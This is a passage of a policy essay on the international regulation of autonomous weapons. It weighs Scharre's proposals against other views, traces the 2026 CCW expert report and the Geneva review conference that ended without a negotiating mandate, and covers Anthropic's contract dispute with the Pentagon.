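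That defence is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his other arguments. Scharre dismissed "meaningful human control" as vague when campaigners wanted to base a ban on it, and he considers a clear line essential for restraint in war. His own rule has no clear line. It also limits how armies use a weapon, and he and Lamberth found that agreements of that type had usually failed. The rule makes more sense as a standard for armies that already want to obey the law. Scharre said in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that "what's most effective is what states adhere to", and that discussion of the human role looked more promising than the argument over a ban.

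In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) suggests how an army could make the rule more precise. Deveraux argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and define human judgment across the whole process. In Deveraux's view, people are always involved because they design the weapon and decide when and where to use it. Deveraux would have the military train and certify everyone who plans attacks with these weapons, make them complete a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and require an investigation when something goes wrong. A database could record the failures, as one does for aviation accidents.

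A checklist would remove some of the vagueness. But Deveraux would let planning by a trained and certified staff satisfy the requirement for human judgment, and a staff can complete every step without learning much about what a drone will encounter. Deveraux also warns against sweeping restrictions and would set most limits mission by mission. Scharre would require limits on area, time and targets for every use, which is harder for an army to weaken under pressure.

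### Approval by regulation

Russell's first objection to a size limit, that it would make killing by machine acceptable, also applies to the human judgment rule. Scharre concedes that the rule would "legitimize" autonomous weapons when armies followed it. This concession matters little for ship defences and radar-hunting weapons, which armies already have and no treaty forbids.

The harm could be much greater with weapons that target people, because states might adopt Scharre's rule without his ban and end up approving the weapons he wants to outlaw. The Bakhmut drones operated in a defined area and could fly only as long as their batteries lasted. A commander who was sure that only enemy soldiers were there might have judged the attack lawful. But no commander could have known which of those soldiers would be wounded or trying to surrender when the drones arrived.

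Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, would rather hold people responsible under the law of war than ban any autonomous weapons. In June 2026, in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, he rejected a ban for reasons close to Scharre's, mainly that there is no clear line and that cheating through software is easy. He would give everyone involved, from designers and testers to commanders and political leaders, a legal duty to make sure a weapon complies with the law. Some might be liable even without fault. An official would certify each weapon, much as regulators certify aircraft.

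This goes well beyond existing law, and Kendall even suggests tolerating less civilian harm from autonomous weapons than the law now allows. His scheme would also need a standard for what a commander must know before launching one. Scharre's rule would provide that standard, so the two proposals are more compatible than Kendall's opposition to a ban might suggest.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that accountability can work without new rules. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose jammed drone unforeseeably killed someone would probably escape prosecution. Investigators might not even be able to establish what the drone had seen. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". But they also selected the petrol station, which gives a prosecutor somewhere to start. The argument is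 much stronger for a drone that roams a province. Under Scharre's rule, investigators could ask what the commander knew and what limits the commander set. They could answer both questions without knowing what the drone saw, though they would still need the army's records.

### Testing, nuclear weapons and drone encounters

Scharre wants the United States to share its best methods for testing military AI with other countries. It already explains how it reviews the legality of new weapons without publishing individual reviews, and he thinks it could do something similar for testing. By February 2024, more than 50 governments had joined an American-led declaration on responsible military AI that includes a commitment to adequate testing. Armies have a selfish reason to cooperate, since they do not want their weapons to attack their own troops. But better methods help only armies that want to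 avoid harming civilians, and Ukrainian air defence officials say Russia has been trying out its autonomous drones on petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia.

Scharre told the Harvard International Review that human control of nuclear weapons is "a pretty low bar". The United States and Britain committed to it in 2022, and he wants them to persuade the other nuclear powers, ideally through an agreement among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. China moved closer in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia is the harder case because it inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which Russian officials said in 2018 still worked. Perimeter uses sensors to detect a nuclear attack and, if the country's leaders do not respond, passes launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a bunker. Because an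 officer makes the final decision, Russia could promise human control and keep Perimeter, so an agreement would have to specify which humans decide and what they must know.

The rules for drone encounters are meant to prevent the accidental escalation that Scharre fears. His model is a 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow that reduced incidents between their navies. Iran shot down an American drone over the Strait of Hormuz in 2019, and a Russian fighter caused another to crash in the Black Sea in 2023. People controlled both drones remotely and could decide how to respond, whereas an autonomous drone with orders to fire back would have done so. In *Army of None*, Scharre suggested that "robotic vehicles should not fire unless fired upon" and that any return fire should be limited. He expected such rules to collapse once a war began, but their purpose is to stop one from starting.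 Their drawback in peacetime is that a drone that may not shoot first cannot stop anyone from seizing it, as China did with the American underwater drone.

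## The UN talks and where the rules stand

The CCW, the treaty behind the Geneva talks, dates from 1980. It has a general framework and five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, and countries choose which protocols to join. Of the 128 parties, 111 had joined the protocol against blinding lasers by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report.

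The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that the other 127 want. This practice keeps the major military powers in the talks, because the rest cannot outvote them, but the parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they agreed to set up a group of governmental experts, open to every party, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2017 Scharre advised the group to focus on the human role.

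In 2023 governments gave the talks a more definite aim and also began to work outside them. The United States launched its political declaration on responsible military AI, which has no legal force. In November the CCW parties told the expert group to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, an instrument can be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines, so states that disagreed about binding law could all accept the task. In December the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons.

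### What the experts agreed

The expert group finished its report on 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains the nearest thing yet to an agreed definition. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by an operator, causing loss of life. A weapon does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. Scharre draws a similar distinction. A HARM would fall outside the description, while a Harpy would probably fall within it.

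In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out a problem with the wording. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. The equipment that counts as part of the "weapon" could then change from one attack to the next, and states might have to legally review sensors that nobody designed as part of a weapon. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. Scharre's warning that lines between weapons blur on close inspection seems to apply to this definition too.

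On the substance, the report is weaker than both Scharre's proposals and the two-part treaty that the ICRC wants.

| | Scharre | September 2026 report | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other prohibitions | None | Restates limits on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Weapons whose effects are unpredictable |
| Limits on area and time | Required for every use | "Appropriate" limits, as a way of complying with the law | Required for the weapons that remain legal |
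| What the commander must know | Specific facts about the target, weapon, surroundings and context | It must be possible to understand the weapon's use and likely effects | Enough to predict the weapon's effects |

According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. It was already illegal to use a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. A proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not make it into the final text.

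The need for consensus led the group to cut disputed text from its report. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained on the Thursday before the group finished why he had removed one paragraph. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had. He suggested that later negotiations could return to the paragraph, which Austria said had covered manufacturing, among other things. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the loss of further provisions, including references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable.

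The chair also softened the requirement on information. He reasoned that it is hard to ensure people understand a weapon, so the text requires only that they *can* understand its use and effects. A commander could meet that standard by knowing how a radar-hunting drone generally behaves, without knowing that a radar in its search area is next to a hospital.

But the report does say that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The experts therefore accepted a loose version of Scharre's human judgment rule but not his ban on weapons that target people, a combination that could legitimise those weapons.

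### Rival plans for November

The experts left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the parties to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Their plan provided for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by that year's annual meeting. It would have built on the September report. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the plan named no weapons to prohibit.

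Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower version with 15 days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028. Britain, France and Germany favoured talks that left the legal status of the result open.

The United States proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for governments to ratify it. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly.

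Scharre's research partly supports the American position, since he and Lamberth found that making past agreements legally binding had made little difference to whether states kept to them. But the timetable undermines the argument. If the main attraction of voluntary rules is that states can adopt and revise them quickly, it is hard to see why a first version should take three years, especially when they already have a consensus report to start from.

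Russia objected to any new rules. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions and said that autonomous weapons had great advantages, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Russia also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied, in effect, that ten years of discussion were enough and that another round would not settle the remaining disputes.

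### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, and the parties never adopted one. A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty then made concessions. On Friday the draft mentioned a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then simply a protocol. Later versions replaced this with an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. By about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and left its legal force to be decided later.

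Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates said the head of its team claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, the text read "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The parties' mandate gives the expert group two years to draft an instrument by consensus. The draft is to set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. It will meet for ten days a year, and its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. In 2028 it is to report to the parties' annual meeting and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The report also requires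 consensus, so any party can block that recommendation.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought.

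That last judgment goes a little too far. The Americans did not get a process lasting until 2031 or a promise that the result would be voluntary, and the group, whose previous task was to collect elements for an instrument, now has to write one. But the Swiss ministry's description is generous, because the parties settled none of the questions that divided them. A state that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still object to the word "protocol" in 2028.

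### What the numbers mean

Support for binding rules has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said in a joint statement that the experts' draft was good enough to begin negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiating, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots raised its count to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

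The Campaign counted states that support binding law, but those states may not agree on what it should contain. For example, a government could support a treaty but oppose a ban on weapons that target people.

A larger number of countries, 163, voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, on 29 October 2026. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained.

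The total exceeds the CCW's membership because every UN member can vote in the committee. It also includes countries that may not want a treaty, since the resolution did not say the instrument had to be binding. The vote is good evidence that most governments want negotiations, but weaker evidence that they want new law. It was also only a committee vote, and the full Assembly votes separately on the resolutions its committees send it, usually in December.

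Supporters of a treaty could stop waiting for consensus in the CCW and negotiate through the General Assembly or among themselves. Governments wrote the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW, where no opponent could veto them. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and those that voted against even a call for negotiations are unlikely to join. The countries that most want autonomous weapons would remain free to use them, which is the result Scharre expects from a total ban.

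A CCW protocol would have the same limitation. Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join, yet it kept objecting until after three in the morning. Presumably it did not want other countries to have a written standard for judging its conduct. If so, Russia seems to think that rules it has not accepted can still cause it trouble, and the Campaign's faith in stigma looks less naive than Scharre and Lamberth suggest.

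The conference was a poor test of Scharre's belief that narrower limits have a better chance than a total ban, because Russia rejected negotiations before anyone had settled what the talks would cover. It did show that a modest proposal is not enough to get Russia to negotiate. After November, adopting his measures separately looks more practical than a single agreement in Geneva. Willing states could share testing methods or agree on rules for drone encounters without Russia's permission, although rules for encounters would do little good unless likely opponents joined.

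### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Without international rules, each government sets its own. In early 2026 an American company, Anthropic, tried to impose limits by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. When they failed to agree, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in March the company went to court.

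The demand for "any lawful purpose" included fully autonomous weapons, since no treaty forbids them and Directive 3000.09 allows the Pentagon to approve them. Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter limit than the military had set for itself.

Scharre saw the dispute as being about who sets the rules. Both sides have good arguments. A company knows where its models are unreliable and has reason to keep them out of weapons they cannot safely control. But voters did not choose its executives, and a military that let each supplier write its own conditions would have a different policy for every contract. A company's refusal also has limited effect, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor.

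Congress could settle the matter for all suppliers. If it passed the draft defence bill's requirement that operators be able to shut a weapon off, and allowed no exceptions, the Pentagon could not use weapons that are fully autonomous in Scharre's sense. That would achieve much of what Anthropic wanted on weapons, and an elected legislature would have made the decision.
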